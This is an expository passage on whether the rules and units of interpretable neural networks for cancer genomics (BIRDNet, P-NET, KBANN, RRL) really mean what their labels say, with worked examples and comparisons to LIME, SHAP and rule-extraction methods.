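The HER2 rule has a well-known biological basis. HER2-positive tumours carry extra copies of a stretch of chromosome 17 that contains the gene ERBB2. STARD3 and GRB7 lie on the same stretch, so tumours often copy them together. All five top HER2 rules pair genes from this region. The top rule in an earlier version of the paper also did. It used PGAP3 and ERBB2 and had almost the same precision and lift. A specialist would find this repetition reassuring, but the five rules amount to one finding. They also don't show that STARD3 influences GRB7, because the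 extra copies explain why both are high.

Dash also cites earlier research to interpret the other three METABRIC rules. ROPN1 and ROPN1B are associated with the basal subtype, low UBE2C and AURKA fit the slow cell division of luminal A tumours, and CCL5 fits the many immune cells found in claudin-low tumours. In TCGA RNA-seq, the five top rules for lung adenocarcinoma all pair genes for surfactant, the substance that keeps the lung's air sacs open. Dash presents the glioma, colon and cervical rules only as regularities in the data, without independent validation, and offers no biological explanation for the invasive breast rule. Dash bases the interpretations on published research rather than new experiments, and discloses using the language model Claude Opus to help interpret some of the rules.

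Choosing the most precise of up to 5,000 units on the held-back samples favours units that happened to do well on those samples, so the chosen unit's measured precision may be too high. A second set of held-back samples would give a fairer estimate. Precision can also be based on very few samples. A unit that is active on only three samples, two of them from the right class, would have a precision of 0.67. The support shows whether a figure is based on so few samples.

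The other is that none of the four figures uses the network's prediction. They compare the unit's activity with the true class, so a unit could have excellent precision even if the classifier head gave it a weight of zero. So the list of top rules for a class shows what the units detect, but not which units the network relies on.

### Tracing one prediction through BIRDNet

To find out which units contributed to a single prediction, Dash uses *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This method starts from the score of the predicted class and divides it among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. A unit's contribution is its output multiplied by the weight on its link. The method then divides each unit's share among that unit's own inputs in the same way, until it reaches the features. In the basic version, input i receives the relevance

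Rᵢ = (xᵢwᵢ₁/z₁)R₁ + (xᵢwᵢ₂/z₂)R₂ + …,

where R₁ and R₂ are the relevances of the units that i feeds, z₁ and z₂ are the total inputs to those units, xᵢ is the value of i, and the w's are the weights on its links.

Suppose units p, q and r contribute 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5 to a class score of 3.0. These contributions are the units' relevances. If three quarters of p's input came from one rule unit and a quarter from another, those two rule units receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5 from p. A rule unit that feeds several later units receives a share of relevance from each.

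Dash follows a tumour from TCGA RNA-seq that BIRDNet correctly classified as head and neck squamous cell carcinoma, with a probability of 1.00. Read from the genes to the class, the path has four steps:

1. The genes KRT6A and KRT16 are 2.04 and 2.28 standard deviations above their means in this tumour. Both code for keratins, and high levels fit the squamous cells in which this cancer starts.
2. They feed first-layer unit 15, named "if KRT6A is high, then KRT16 is high". If its two weights were equal, the genes would receive 47% and 53% of its relevance.
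3. Unit 15 feeds a second-layer unit that stands for an implication between it and first-layer unit 1801.
4. That unit feeds unit 13 of the classifier head, which contributes to the score for head and neck cancer.

Unit 15 also feeds another second-layer unit, as does a rule about KRT16 and SFN. A parallel branch uses the genes CEACAM6, SFN and LAMC2. The explanation is therefore a branching diagram, with several related rules supporting the same prediction. The keratins may also explain why the cervical rule in the table has such low precision. That rule uses KRT6A too, and a unit that responds to squamous cells would be active in squamous cancers of several organs.

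The fourth step passes through the dense classifier head. Unit 13 can take input from all 5,000 second-layer units. Each of those has two first-layer inputs, and each input has two genes, so about 20,000 paths lead from a gene to unit 13 alone. A path can be a sensible example of the evidence but contribute little to the score, so a reader also needs to know its share of the relevance.

Dash contrasts BIRDNet's traceable predictions with post-hoc explanations and surrogate models. The tracing uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs no surrogate because it works from the network's own weights and outputs. But this is also an attribution method applied after training, and it works on ordinary dense networks too. BIRDNet's masks improve the result by linking each first-layer unit's relevance to exactly two named genes, though they do not determine how much relevance the unit receives.

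The relevance each input receives depends partly on the version of the method. If a unit receives 5.0 from one input and −4.9 from another, its total is only 0.1. If the unit's relevance is 2.0, the basic formula would assign 100 to the first input and −98 to the second. Other versions limit such extreme values in different ways, so they can highlight different paths for the same tumour and network.

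### Why the output layer matters

Networks that learn their rules and then round their weights to true-or-false conditions have exact or nearly exact rules in their hidden layers. The part of the network after those rules determines whether a reader can interpret each rule separately.

Perreault and colleagues compared the Neural Logic Network, which has an OR output, with RRL, which uses a weighted sum, on 958 finished tic-tac-toe boards. Both classified every board correctly. In all five training runs, the Neural Logic Network learned exactly the eight winning lines as its rules. RRL learned an average of 314 rules with about two conditions each, and these included an average of six of the eight winning lines.

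Rules with two conditions can help a network detect a winning line in tic-tac-toe. For example, the network can have an AND unit for each pair of squares on a common line, which is on when both squares hold a ×, and add up these units. A complete top row turns on three units. ×s in the two top corners and the centre also turn on three, because each pair lies on a different line, but the three squares together don't form a line. The weighted sum needs other rules to tell these two boards apart, and those rules may need further corrections. The sum can then be right on every board, even though no single rule means "× has won".

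With an OR output, one true rule is enough to make the output true. In the soft version, adding rules can't lower the output, so a rule with a value of 0.9 guarantees an output of at least 0.9. With three or more classes, this doesn't guarantee the prediction, because the network predicts the class with the highest output, and a rule for another class may reach 0.95. In a weighted sum, a rule determines the prediction by itself only if its weight exceeds the total the other rules could contribute against it, which is unlikely with hundreds of rules.

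Perreault and colleagues' networks for chronic kidney disease show the difference. One of the four rules in the Neural Logic Network is "if the patient has diabetes, then the patient has kidney disease". In the RRL network, diabetes adds 0.31 to the score for kidney disease, while a serum creatinine of at most 1.27 mg/dl subtracts 1.00. The first network therefore diagnoses kidney disease in a patient with diabetes and low creatinine, regardless of the other measurements. In the second, the low creatinine more than cancels the effect of diabetes. The Neural Logic Network's rule is easier to read, and a doctor can immediately object that many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. The rule fits the 400 patients in the data, and Perreault and colleagues present such rules only as suggestions for further research. They also find RRL's list of weighted risk factors useful, although using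 it takes a small calculation for each patient.

Differences other than the output layer may also contribute to RRL's long rule lists. The RRL networks for tic-tac-toe had 1,024 logical units, compared with the Neural Logic Network's 128, and the two designs use different training methods. An OR output also doesn't guarantee that a network finds the right rules. On MONK-2, whose true description has 15 AND rules, the Neural Logic Network recovered eight on average, and RRL recovered none. Yet RRL's predictions had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 95%, compared with 79% for the Neural Logic Network.

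A network can get a perfect score with rules that nobody would give as a definition. In a preliminary test on tic-tac-toe, one Neural Logic Network learned that × wins by filling a row or column, but for the diagonals it learned that × wins if either one has no ○ on it. This rule works on the finished boards in the data, but it would also count an empty board as a win for ×.

Individual rules are harder to interpret in BIRDNet's classifier head than in RRL's weighted sum. In a weighted sum, a rule's contribution to a class always has the same sign, so a reader knows which class the rule favours. BIRDNet first passes its rules through another layer of ReLU units. A rule can raise a class's score through one unit and lower it through another, so its overall effect depends on which units are active for a given patient. A fixed list of weights therefore cannot replace tracing individual predictions.

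### Units in the second layer

A first-layer unit is readable because its inputs have names, but a second-layer unit takes its inputs from other units. In KBANN, the expert's rules name those units too. A reader can then understand the extracted rule "a promoter has a site near −35 and a site near −10" without looking up how the network recognises either site, provided that the two units still do what their names suggest after training.

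The inputs to BIRDNet's second-layer units are labelled only with index numbers. In the head and neck example, a reader has to look up units 15 and 1801 and combine their rules. If the second-layer implication has the form "if high, then high", it reads "if the unit for 'if KRT6A is high, then KRT16 is high' is high, then unit 1801 is high", and the reader still has to replace "unit 1801" with its own implication. In pure logic, an implication between two implications over four different genes is true for 13 of the 16 combinations of high and low, and few readers could say which 13. Dash acknowledges that these units are no longer immediately readable, but considers the loss limited because none of the networks has more than two rule layers.

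Perreault and colleagues point out that a deeper unit is harder to read both because its definition is longer and because the patterns of inputs that activate it are more complex. In the RRL networks they trained, rules averaged between 1.1 and 2.6 conditions in those with one logical layer and 4.0 in the census network, the only one with two.

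## Testing whether a unit still means its rule

Rules extracted from a trained network are only as good as the names of its units. Towell and Shavlik label each rule they extract from a KBANN unit with the name the unit had before training, such as "minus-35" for one of the two sites where the enzyme touches a promoter. They stated in 1991 that this assumes training does not significantly shift the meaning of units.

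### How far Towell and Shavlik checked the assumption

Their only evidence in that paper is a one-sentence statement that an examination of trained networks validates the assumption. In a companion paper from the same year, Towell and colleagues write more cautiously that observation suggests it is valid. By 1993 the claim was that meanings are "usually" quite stable. None of the three papers reports how many units were examined, what counted as a shift in meaning, or how many units shifted.

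It is hard to choose a criterion for whether a unit has kept its meaning, because training KBANN is meant to change its rules. If the minus-35 unit first required an exact match and later accepts one wrong letter, it computes a different rule, but most biologists would say that it still detects the same site. If it came to respond to letters near position −10 instead, its name would be wrong. The criterion therefore has to specify how much a rule can change before the unit no longer has the same meaning.

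Towell and Shavlik came closest to a controlled test by using artificial problems whose correct rules they knew. In MONK-1, an example belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Towell and Shavlik damaged every rule by deleting, adding, swapping or negating conditions, built a KBANN network from the damaged rules, trained it, and extracted rules from the trained network. The extracted rules were correct for four of the five kinds of damage and contained several useless conditions for the fifth. On MONK-2, the related problem described earlier, the networks could not fit their training examples under 7 of 15 kinds of damage, but whenever the extraction method learned the problem, its rules were correct.

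These results show that extraction can track changes in a unit's rule. They give little evidence about whether a unit's name still fits, because the rules in these problems lead straight to the class and have no named intermediate conclusions. The splice-junction networks give some evidence that separate training runs produce similar rules. Towell and colleagues trained them ten times, with any two training sets sharing about 89% of their examples. In a typical set of rules from the units they had added by hand, 14 of the 20 conditions appeared in at least six of the other nine runs. But those units started with random weights and no names, so this result doesn't show whether a unit keeps its original meaning during training.

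A unit's meaning is most likely to shift when the expert's rules lack something the problem needs, as the earlier example of the forgotten rule showed. Towell and Shavlik suggested that a program should at least flag units whose meaning has shifted a lot.

A direct check would have taken little effort. Each original rule is either true or false for every example, so one can count how often the trained unit's output, rounded to 0 or 1, still matches it. A low count would show a specialist which units to look at first, but it would not prove that a unit's name is wrong, since the revised rule may be better.

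### A BIRDNet unit compared with its name

The same check can be applied to BIRDNet's units, and it can begin before training. Dash writes that "every trained unit keeps a stable symbolic identity". The following calculation is derived from Dash's published definitions for a single unit, not measured on a trained network.

The unit named "if a is high, then b is high" has weights of 1 on both inputs and a bias of 0. The inputs are standardised, so a value of 3 is three standard deviations above the feature's mean. In this example, the threshold between high and low is each feature's mean.

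| a | b | Is the rule true? | Weighted sum | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | no | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −3 | no | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | 0 |

The unit activates on the sample with values 3 and −1, which breaks the rule, and stays inactive on the sample with values −1 and −1, which satisfies it. Batch normalisation between the weighted sum and the ReLU does not change this at the start of training. Both features have a mean of zero, so their sum does too, and normalisation only rescales it, which does not change its sign.

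How often the unit's output differs from the rule it is named after depends on the data. Suppose two genes are each either on or off, and 1,000 samples divide as follows.

| a | b | Samples | Is the rule true? | Weighted sum | Is the unit active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 180 | yes | 3.0 | yes |
| high | low | 20 | no | 1.0 | yes |
| low | high | 320 | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| low | low | 480 | yes | −1.5 | no |

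Gene a is high in 20% of the samples, so its standardised values are 2 and −0.5, and gene b is high in half, so its values are 1 and −1. The implication fails in 2% of samples, compared with 10% if the genes were unrelated, and it easily passes both of BIRDNet's tests. It holds in 980 of the 1,000 samples. But the unit computes "a is high OR b is high", so it is active on only 500 of those 980 and also on all 20 exceptions. The unit therefore agrees with the rule on 500 samples, while a unit that was always on would agree on 980.

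The signs of the starting weights cause the mismatch. As the truth table for threshold units showed, a unit that computes "if a, then b" needs a negative weight on a, a positive weight on b, and a bias that keeps the unit on when both are false. The table below compares the signs each implication needs with the signs BIRDNet gives it.

| Rule | Signs that compute it (a, b) | BIRDNet's starting signs (a, b) | Output is largest when |
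|---|---|---|---|
| if a is high, then b is high | −, + | +, + | both are high |
| if a is low, then b is low | +, − | −, − | both are low |
| if a is high, then b is low | −, − | +, − | a is high and b is low |
| if a is low, then b is high | +, + | −, + | a is low and b is high |

In every row, the weight on b has the right sign but the weight on a has the wrong sign. BIRDNet's starting weights favour samples where the rule's condition and conclusion both hold. This criterion is narrower than the implication and probably more useful for telling classes apart.

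As the XIST example showed, an implication and its contrapositive, which states the same rule another way, start with opposite signs. If their weights are equal in size, every sample with a nonzero sum activates exactly one of the two units. Dash's top rule for luminal A breast cancer, "if UBE2C is low, then AURKA is low", starts out favouring tumours in which both genes are low. This fits the slow cell division of luminal A tumours. Written as "if AURKA is high, then UBE2C is high", the same rule would start out favouring fast-dividing tumours. Dash allows at most one unit for each pair of features, so only one version enters the network. Both versions have the same exceptions and the same expected number of them, so the p-value cannot be used to choose between them. The choice must depend on some detail of the procedure, such as the order of the columns.

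Training then adjusts the two weights. The mask still blocks every other input, but Dash describes no constraint on the weights' signs during training. A unit can end with any of the four pairs of signs, including the pair that responds most strongly to exceptions to its rule, and its label doesn't change.

BIRDNet's design guarantees only the wiring claim of the three claims about rule units. The computation claim is false for the starting weights in these examples, and nothing in the training encourages a unit to compute the truth value of its implication. A more modest label would often be accurate. For the HER2 unit with two positive weights, "STARD3 and GRB7 together are high" would be a better description than an implication, though even this label needs checking against the trained weights.

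### Why importance scores change between training runs

P-NET's units have no truth tables to check, so the comparable test is whether their importance scores reflect the data or are artifacts of how the network was trained and wired.

Fortelny and Bock first studied this with simulated gene networks, in which they knew which units should matter. In one simulation, two hidden units were interchangeable because either could carry the information the output needed. Across repeated training runs, one unit tended to be more important when the other was less important (correlation −0.79). A researcher who trained the network only once might therefore have reported either unit as the important one.

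Dropout on hidden units largely fixed this by making training spread the weights over both units, and the correlation between them rose to 0.99. On real data about T cells, immune cells whose receptor activates a well-studied chain of signals, 10% dropout raised the median correlation between training runs from 0.74 to 0.91. The network predicted almost as well as before, with its AUROC (the probability of ranking a random stimulated cell above a random unstimulated one) falling from 0.984 to 0.982.

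Repeatable scores can still be wrong. Dropout gives two interchangeable units similar weights because the data cannot separate them, but perhaps only one of the two proteins is active in the living cell. The stable result fairly reflects the data, which support only the conclusion that one or both may matter.

The number of connections a unit has also distorts its score. In another simulation, every input predicted the output equally well, but one upper-layer unit connected to eight units below it and scored higher than its neighbour, which connected to only two. Biological databases contain many highly connected nodes, partly because researchers have studied some genes far more than others.

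A network's top units can match the literature even when its connections have been shuffled, which undermines the common practice of validating a network by looking those units up. Fortelny and Bock trained shuffled versions of their T-cell network. Before any correction for wiring, the high-scoring units of the shuffled networks included about as many known regulators of T-cell signalling as those of the real one, because the shuffling had preserved enough of the original structure to produce a plausible list. After correction, the real network was among the best.

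### Retraining P-NET

Esser-Skala and Fortelny applied these tests to P-NET, which its developers had published with scores from one pair of random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights). They reproduced the original network, then trained it 50 more times with other seeds. All the networks predicted metastasis about equally well, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the published one. Many units kept similar scores, but a significant number of the original scores diverged from those of the retrained networks. In the fifth and sixth layers, the unit ranked first in the original network ranked second in the others.

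A second model, DTox, which predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. Correlations between the scores of retrained networks ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so some pairs of networks had nearly opposite scores.

To find out how much P-NET's wiring contributes to its units' scores, Esser-Skala and Fortelny replaced the patients' data with artificial inputs. Every gene was mutated and had extra copies in the metastatic samples, and was normal in all the others. Any single gene then predicts the class perfectly, so differences between the units' scores can only come from the network. The scores still differed clearly, and the differences recurred in all the retrained networks. The top-ranked units scored far higher on the real data than on this control, but many lower-ranked units scored as high or higher on the control.

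The opposite control kept the real genetic data but assigned the labels "metastatic" and "primary" at random. The networks then had no real link between data and labels to learn, and their AUROC on new samples was close to 0.5. Yet they too produced consistent scores, on a similar scale to the real ones. These scores correlated with the original scores at 0.48, compared with 0.25 for scores from the perfectly predictive inputs. A likely reason is that shuffling the labels left the patients' data intact, so a gene mutated in many patients could still stand out, whereas the artificial inputs made all genes alike.

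P-NET already corrected for units with many direct connections. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found this insufficient, because the scores correlated more strongly with a unit's position in the whole network than with its number of neighbours. Units scored high if many other units could reach them through some path, or if many of the shortest paths ran through them.

#### Subtracting the background

One way to account for a unit's position in the network is to average its scores over the retrained networks and subtract its average score in networks trained on shuffled labels. A positive difference means that the unit matters more than its position alone would predict.

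Three genes show the effect. AR, the gene for the androgen receptor, had a strongly positive difference, consistent with extensive research on the role of male hormones in prostate cancer. MDM4 also had a positive difference, and P-NET's developers had supported its role with laboratory experiments. TP53, one of the best-known cancer genes, had a high original score but a negative difference. It takes part in so many processes that it stands out in almost any analysis based on biological networks.

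Esser-Skala and Fortelny then trained P-NET on data from four cancers (lung, breast, colorectal and prostate), with 717 to 1,668 samples each. Scores that reflect the biology of each cancer should differ between cancers. The original scores correlated between cancers at 0.55 to 0.83. After the subtraction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47.

The drop is good evidence that the original scores depended heavily on something other than the particular cancer, but weaker evidence that the corrected scores are right. Different cancers may share some causes of metastasis, and the subtraction can remove these along with the bias. Subtracting one noisy estimate from another also lowers correlations by itself, although averaging over 51 networks limits the noise. The negative score for TP53 doesn't show that it is irrelevant to metastasis. The method first gives both sets of scores the same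 distribution, so the differences add up to zero and some units must be negative whatever the biology.

#### Later work

Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-inspired models and found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly, and only one other whose developers had compared its interpretations with those obtained from shuffled labels. Fortelny worked on both the T-cell and P-NET studies, so neither independently confirms the other.

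The later review *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* accepts that interpretations can change with the starting weights or with the division into training and test data. It lists dropout and restrictions on the weights, such as allowing only positive ones, as common ways to stabilise training. Positive weights would also solve part of the problem of naming a unit, because raising its inputs could then never lower its output. *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* compares predictive performance with that of a control network that has the same number of connections placed at random. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) also compares predictive performance, and finds that randomised pathway models did as well as the originals or better. Those comparisons test whether the pathways help prediction, so they don't show whether a network's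 importance scores stay stable when it is retrained.

### Correct predictions from misnamed units

A network's accuracy doesn't show whether its units still match their names. Researchers who build networks with named intermediate units distinguish two ways a unit can stop matching its name.

A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when units learn the wrong concepts but the later layers still turn them into the right answer. Suppose the last layer always computes "fever or cough, but not both", and training corrects only this final answer. If the fever unit comes to mean "no fever" and the cough unit "no cough", the answer stays the same for every patient, because when exactly one of two statements is true, exactly one of their negations is also true. No amount of training data for the final answer could reveal the reversal. If the last layer computed OR instead, the two units could swap meanings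 without changing the answer.

A mask that gives the fever unit only the patient's temperature prevents the exchange but not the reversal. A reversal is even easier in BIRDNet because the classifier head learns its own weights, so it can use a unit's inactivity as evidence for a class just as well as its activity.

*Concept leakage* means that a unit's output correctly indicates its concept but also carries other information that later layers use. For example, a fever unit might output 0.9 for patients with fever and flu, 0.7 for patients with fever but no flu, and 0.1 for everybody else. Rounded at 0.5, its output matches "fever" for every patient, so the unit passes any truth-table test. But a later unit with a threshold of 0.8 can separate the fever patients who have flu from those who don't. The explanation "the network predicted flu because of the fever" would then be false, since other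 patients with fever get a different prediction.

KBANN's extra low-weight links can have a similar effect. In Towell and Shavlik's experiments with damaged MONK rules, some networks classified all their training examples correctly but made mistakes on others, while the rules extracted from them were right on every example. Towell and Shavlik attribute the mistakes to accidental correlations carried by many of these links, which extraction removes. The extracted rules therefore did not always match what the network did.

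Leakage can occur only if a unit's output can fall between true and false. Towell and colleagues found that KBANN units built from rules nearly always end up close to 0 or 1, but that units added later are less likely to, and they sometimes had to steepen the sigmoid to push outputs toward 0 or 1. RRL avoids leakage inside its logical layers by predicting only with rounded weights and true-or-false conditions. BIRDNet is fully exposed to leakage because its classifier head receives the units' numerical outputs. Dash counts a unit as active at any output above zero, so outputs of 0.2 and 5 look the same in the table of rules but different to the classifier head.

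### A checklist

Reading the mask settles the wiring claim. The first two checks below concern the computation claim, and the other three the explanation claim.

1. Compare each unit with its rule's truth table on held-out data, and count satisfied and violated cases separately. The overall figure is misleading for rules that are nearly always true. In the example with 1,000 samples, the unit was active on 51% of the cases that satisfied the rule and silent on none of the 20 that broke it. A held-out fifth of the METABRIC data would contain only about 20 exceptions to a rule that just meets the 5% limit, so the second figure will be rough. To test for leakage, replace the unit's outputs with 0 and a single "on" value, such as its average when active, and see whether the network's predictions change.

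2. Check the signs. The signs of a BIRDNet unit's two weights show which combination of high and low raises its output most. The learned scale in batch normalisation can be negative, which reverses both signs, so the check has to include it. If the signs have changed since the start of training, the unit needs a new label.

3. Train the network repeatedly with different random seeds, and report how much the ranking of the units varies. Dash used the seed 42 for every run, which makes the results reproducible but leaves this variation unmeasured. Repeating the search for implications on different samples is a separate test, because it can change the rules themselves. Where several units are interchangeable, it is safer to report them as a group.

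4. Run control inputs and shuffled labels through the whole procedure, including the choice of the top units. For BIRDNet, one could shuffle the cancer subtypes, retrain, and note the highest precision among the 5,000 first-layer units for each class. A rule from the real data deserves attention only if its precision is clearly above that background.

5. Switch the unit off and measure the change in the predictions. Setting its output to zero is not neutral, because zero is also what the unit sends when it is silent, and the later layers may treat silence as evidence. Exchanging the unit's outputs at random between patients removes the information but keeps the usual range of values. A small change does not prove that the unit is unimportant, since another may carry the same information. For the five closely related HER2 rules, a fair test would disable all five units together and compare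 the effect with that of disabling five others that are active about equally often.

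## Comparing the rules with post-hoc explanations

If a rule unit fails these checks, its label does not describe the network. Post-hoc explanations can also misdescribe the network. Knowing what the common post-hoc methods compute helps in judging whether they are more reliable than the rules.

### How LIME, SHAP and surrogates work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients show how strongly each feature raises or lowers the output for similar cases.

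Suppose a network gives a flu probability of 0.1 to patients with a temperature below 38.0 °C and 0.9 to all others. A doctor wants to know why a patient at 38.5 °C got 0.9. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose LIME uses only three temperatures, with equal weight on the lowest and highest.

| Temperatures tried | Network's outputs | Fitted change per degree |
|---|---|---|
| 38.2, 38.5, 38.8 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
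| 37.5, 38.5, 39.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 35.5, 38.5, 41.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.13 |

The doctor would conclude from the first row that temperature has no influence. The network computes only a threshold at 38.0, and none of the three formulas contains it. In practice, LIME draws thousands of copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different coefficients. Drawing more copies reduces this variation but does not determine how wide the neighbourhood should be.

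SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. It starts from the average output over all patients, fixes this patient's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the average. Since the change depends on which features are already fixed, SHAP averages the changes over every possible order.

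Consider two networks and four equally common kinds of patient.

| Fever | Cough | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.30 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| yes | no | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both networks have an average output of 0.45. For a patient with both symptoms, fixing fever first raises network A's average to 0.60, and adding cough raises it to 0.90. Fever therefore adds 0.15 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, or 0.225 on average, and so does cough. In network B, each symptom adds 0.225 in either order. SHAP gives the same explanation for both networks, although A's output rises only when both symptoms are present, while B's rises by a fixed amount for each. If the cough went away, A's output would fall to 0.30 and B's to 0.45. A variant of SHAP that also scores pairs of features would distinguish the networks, but a table with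 2,000 features has almost 2 million pairs.

A global surrogate imitates the network on all cases. Suppose a network predicts flu exactly when a patient has both a fever and a cough. Of 1,000 patients, 150 have both, 10 have only a fever, and 840 have no fever. A decision tree that tests only for fever agrees with the network on 990 patients, so its fidelity is 99%. Yet it omits the cough condition and disagrees with the network on all 10 patients who have a fever but no cough.

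### Failures in practice

LIME and SHAP often treat related features as independent, so they run the network on combinations of values that hardly ever occur. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* lists this among their serious limitations. For example, tumours tend to copy the HER2 genes STARD3 and GRB7 together, so an artificial tumour with a very high STARD3 value and a very low GRB7 value resembles few real ones, and training did little to make the network's output sensible for it.

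In their 2020 paper *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues built a classifier that judged real defendants by race alone but switched to a harmless feature whenever an input looked like an artificial copy. LIME relies on such copies, so it attributed the decisions to the harmless feature instead of race. The trick worked less well against SHAP.

Different methods can also rank the features differently for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Most had encountered such disagreements in their work and had no principled way to resolve them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* notes that rankings may also differ substantially between classifiers with similar accuracy on the same data, though the explanation method isn't necessarily at fault, since equally accurate models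 can rely on different features.

### Rudin's argument and the case for post-hoc methods

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that some of these failures are unavoidable and that people should use models that are interpretable from the start. An explanation that matched a network perfectly would be equivalent to it and make the network unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, a user cannot tell whether a particular case is in the other 10%.

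Rudin also doubts that opaque models are worth using on tables with meaningful columns, where she finds that simple models are often about as accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. A short list of if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS does.

Post-hoc explanations also have advantages. LIME only has to run the model, so it works equally well on a dense network, a random forest, or a system whose owner keeps the internals secret. The model stays unchanged, so explaining it doesn't reduce its accuracy. A surrogate is also easy to check, because comparing its answers with the network's requires only unlabelled inputs, and users can judge from the resulting fidelity how far to trust it. Rudin's argument about equivalence also has a gap, because a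 list of 10,000 rules can match a network exactly and still be unreadable. An explanation that is wrong in 1% of cases may be more useful than an exact one that nobody can read.

Explanations built into a network can also be unsound. Some networks compute their own feature contributions, and Ji and colleagues warn that without explicit constraints these contributions can reflect accidental correlations or depend on combinations of other features, which makes them unstable.

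### When rule units have perfect fidelity

Rudin's objection does not apply to rule units if the rules make the predictions themselves. The rounded logical layers of RRL and the discretised logic gate networks meet this condition. Their rules, together with the weights or counts that combine them, are the complete model, so the fidelity is 100% by construction. Some extraction methods also reach 100%. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method whose full rule list always gives the same answer as the original network. The list can be long, so the method also offers a shorter selection, which is easier to understand but has lower fidelity.

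If the continuous network stays in use while people read a true-or-false version of it, that version's fidelity to the network has to be measured. Jaimovitch-López, Bergamin and colleagues, in *Integrating L0 regularization into Multi-layer Logical Perceptron for Interpretable Classification*, point out that nothing guarantees the rules in Concept Rule Sets behave like the continuous network. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) tests several designs on tic-tac-toe boards made from images of handwritten digits, training each 30 times. A differentiable logic network failed when its weights became discrete, and the rules from Concept Rule Sets were less accurate than those from the paper's own method.

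The most informative measurements are in *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, by Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues. Their network receives named concepts with values between 0 and 1, and learns how relevant each concept is to a class. A penalty during training concentrates the relevance on a few concepts. The method then rounds the concepts' values, drops every concept less than half as relevant as the top one, and records which combinations of the remaining concepts led to the class. These combinations form a DNF.

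Two steps in this procedure can make the formula differ from what the network computes. A concept with a relative relevance of 0.14 does not appear in the formula, but 14% of its value still reaches the network. Rounding also turns values of 0.1 and 0.7 for two concepts into "false, true", the same result as for 0.2 and 0.9, although the network may classify the two cases differently.

Barbiero and colleagues measured fidelity on unseen cases and compared their design with the ψ network, an earlier design that prunes most of its weights. They also measured consistency, which is how often the same concepts appeared in the formulas across training runs on five different parts of the data.

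| Task | Fidelity, entropy network | Fidelity, ψ network | Consistency, entropy network | Consistency, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 79% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Is a country an electoral democracy? | 91% | 70% | 46% | 72% |
| Odd or even digit | 99.6% | 66% | 100% | 42% |
| Species of a bird (200 species) | 99.9% | 77% | 36% | 21% |

The formula and the network gave different survival predictions for about one in five intensive-care patients, although Barbiero and colleagues call the method explainable by design and not merely post-hoc. The high agreement reported for birds may also overstate how closely the formulas match the network. If agreement was measured separately for each species, a formula that was never true would still match the network about 99.5% of the time, because each species accounts for only about one picture in 200.

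The consistency figures weaken the common argument that rules are more stable than LIME's explanations. On three of the four tasks, fewer than half of the concepts recurred when the training data changed, and decision trees, the textbook example of a readable model, did no better overall. LIME's instability is different because it can give two explanations of the same fixed network, whereas here the network itself changed. But a biologist trying to learn about tumours has reason to worry about both kinds of instability.

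BIRDNet's continuous units feed a dense head, and it has no procedure for turning its list of named implications into predictions. This puts it at a further disadvantage on this test, because nobody can measure how often the list and the network agree. Users of a surrogate with 90% fidelity at least know how often it agrees with the network.

### Extracting rules from an ordinary network

A compromise is to train a dense network without constraints and convert it into rules afterwards. Towell and Shavlik's extraction method does not work on such networks because it needs units that started as an expert's rules. Newer methods avoid this requirement, usually by ignoring what the hidden units mean.

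#### NeSyFOLD

*Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025) describes how NeSyFOLD extracts rules from a trained image network. The network's layers consist of *filters*, small pattern detectors that slide over the picture. NeSyFOLD runs images through the network and uses a threshold to turn the output of each filter in the last filter layer into true or false. A rule-learning program called FOLD-SE-M then turns the resulting table into rules that use the filters as conditions. For a new image, the filters supply the truth values and the rules choose the class.

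The rules replace the network's later layers and have perfect fidelity to the resulting combined model. Their fidelity to the original network is imperfect because the layers they replaced could use the strength of a filter's response, which the rules cannot.

The conditions are initially numbered. If filter 52 responds mostly to bathtubs, the rule "if 52, then bathroom" becomes "if bathtub, then bathroom". This name is a guess from examples, like the pathway names in P-NET. If the filter also responded to sinks, the wording would be wrong even though the rule was still correct.

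#### NeuroRule

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) searches for rules by imitating evolution. It starts with 100 rule sets, favours those that agree most often with the network, and recombines and alters them over 200 generations. Some runs also favour rule sets with fewer conditions. A condition compares a feature, possibly multiplied by a number or raised to a power, with a threshold or another feature. When several rules apply to a patient, each adds a coefficient to its class and the class with the highest total is predicted, so a single rule does not always determine the answer.

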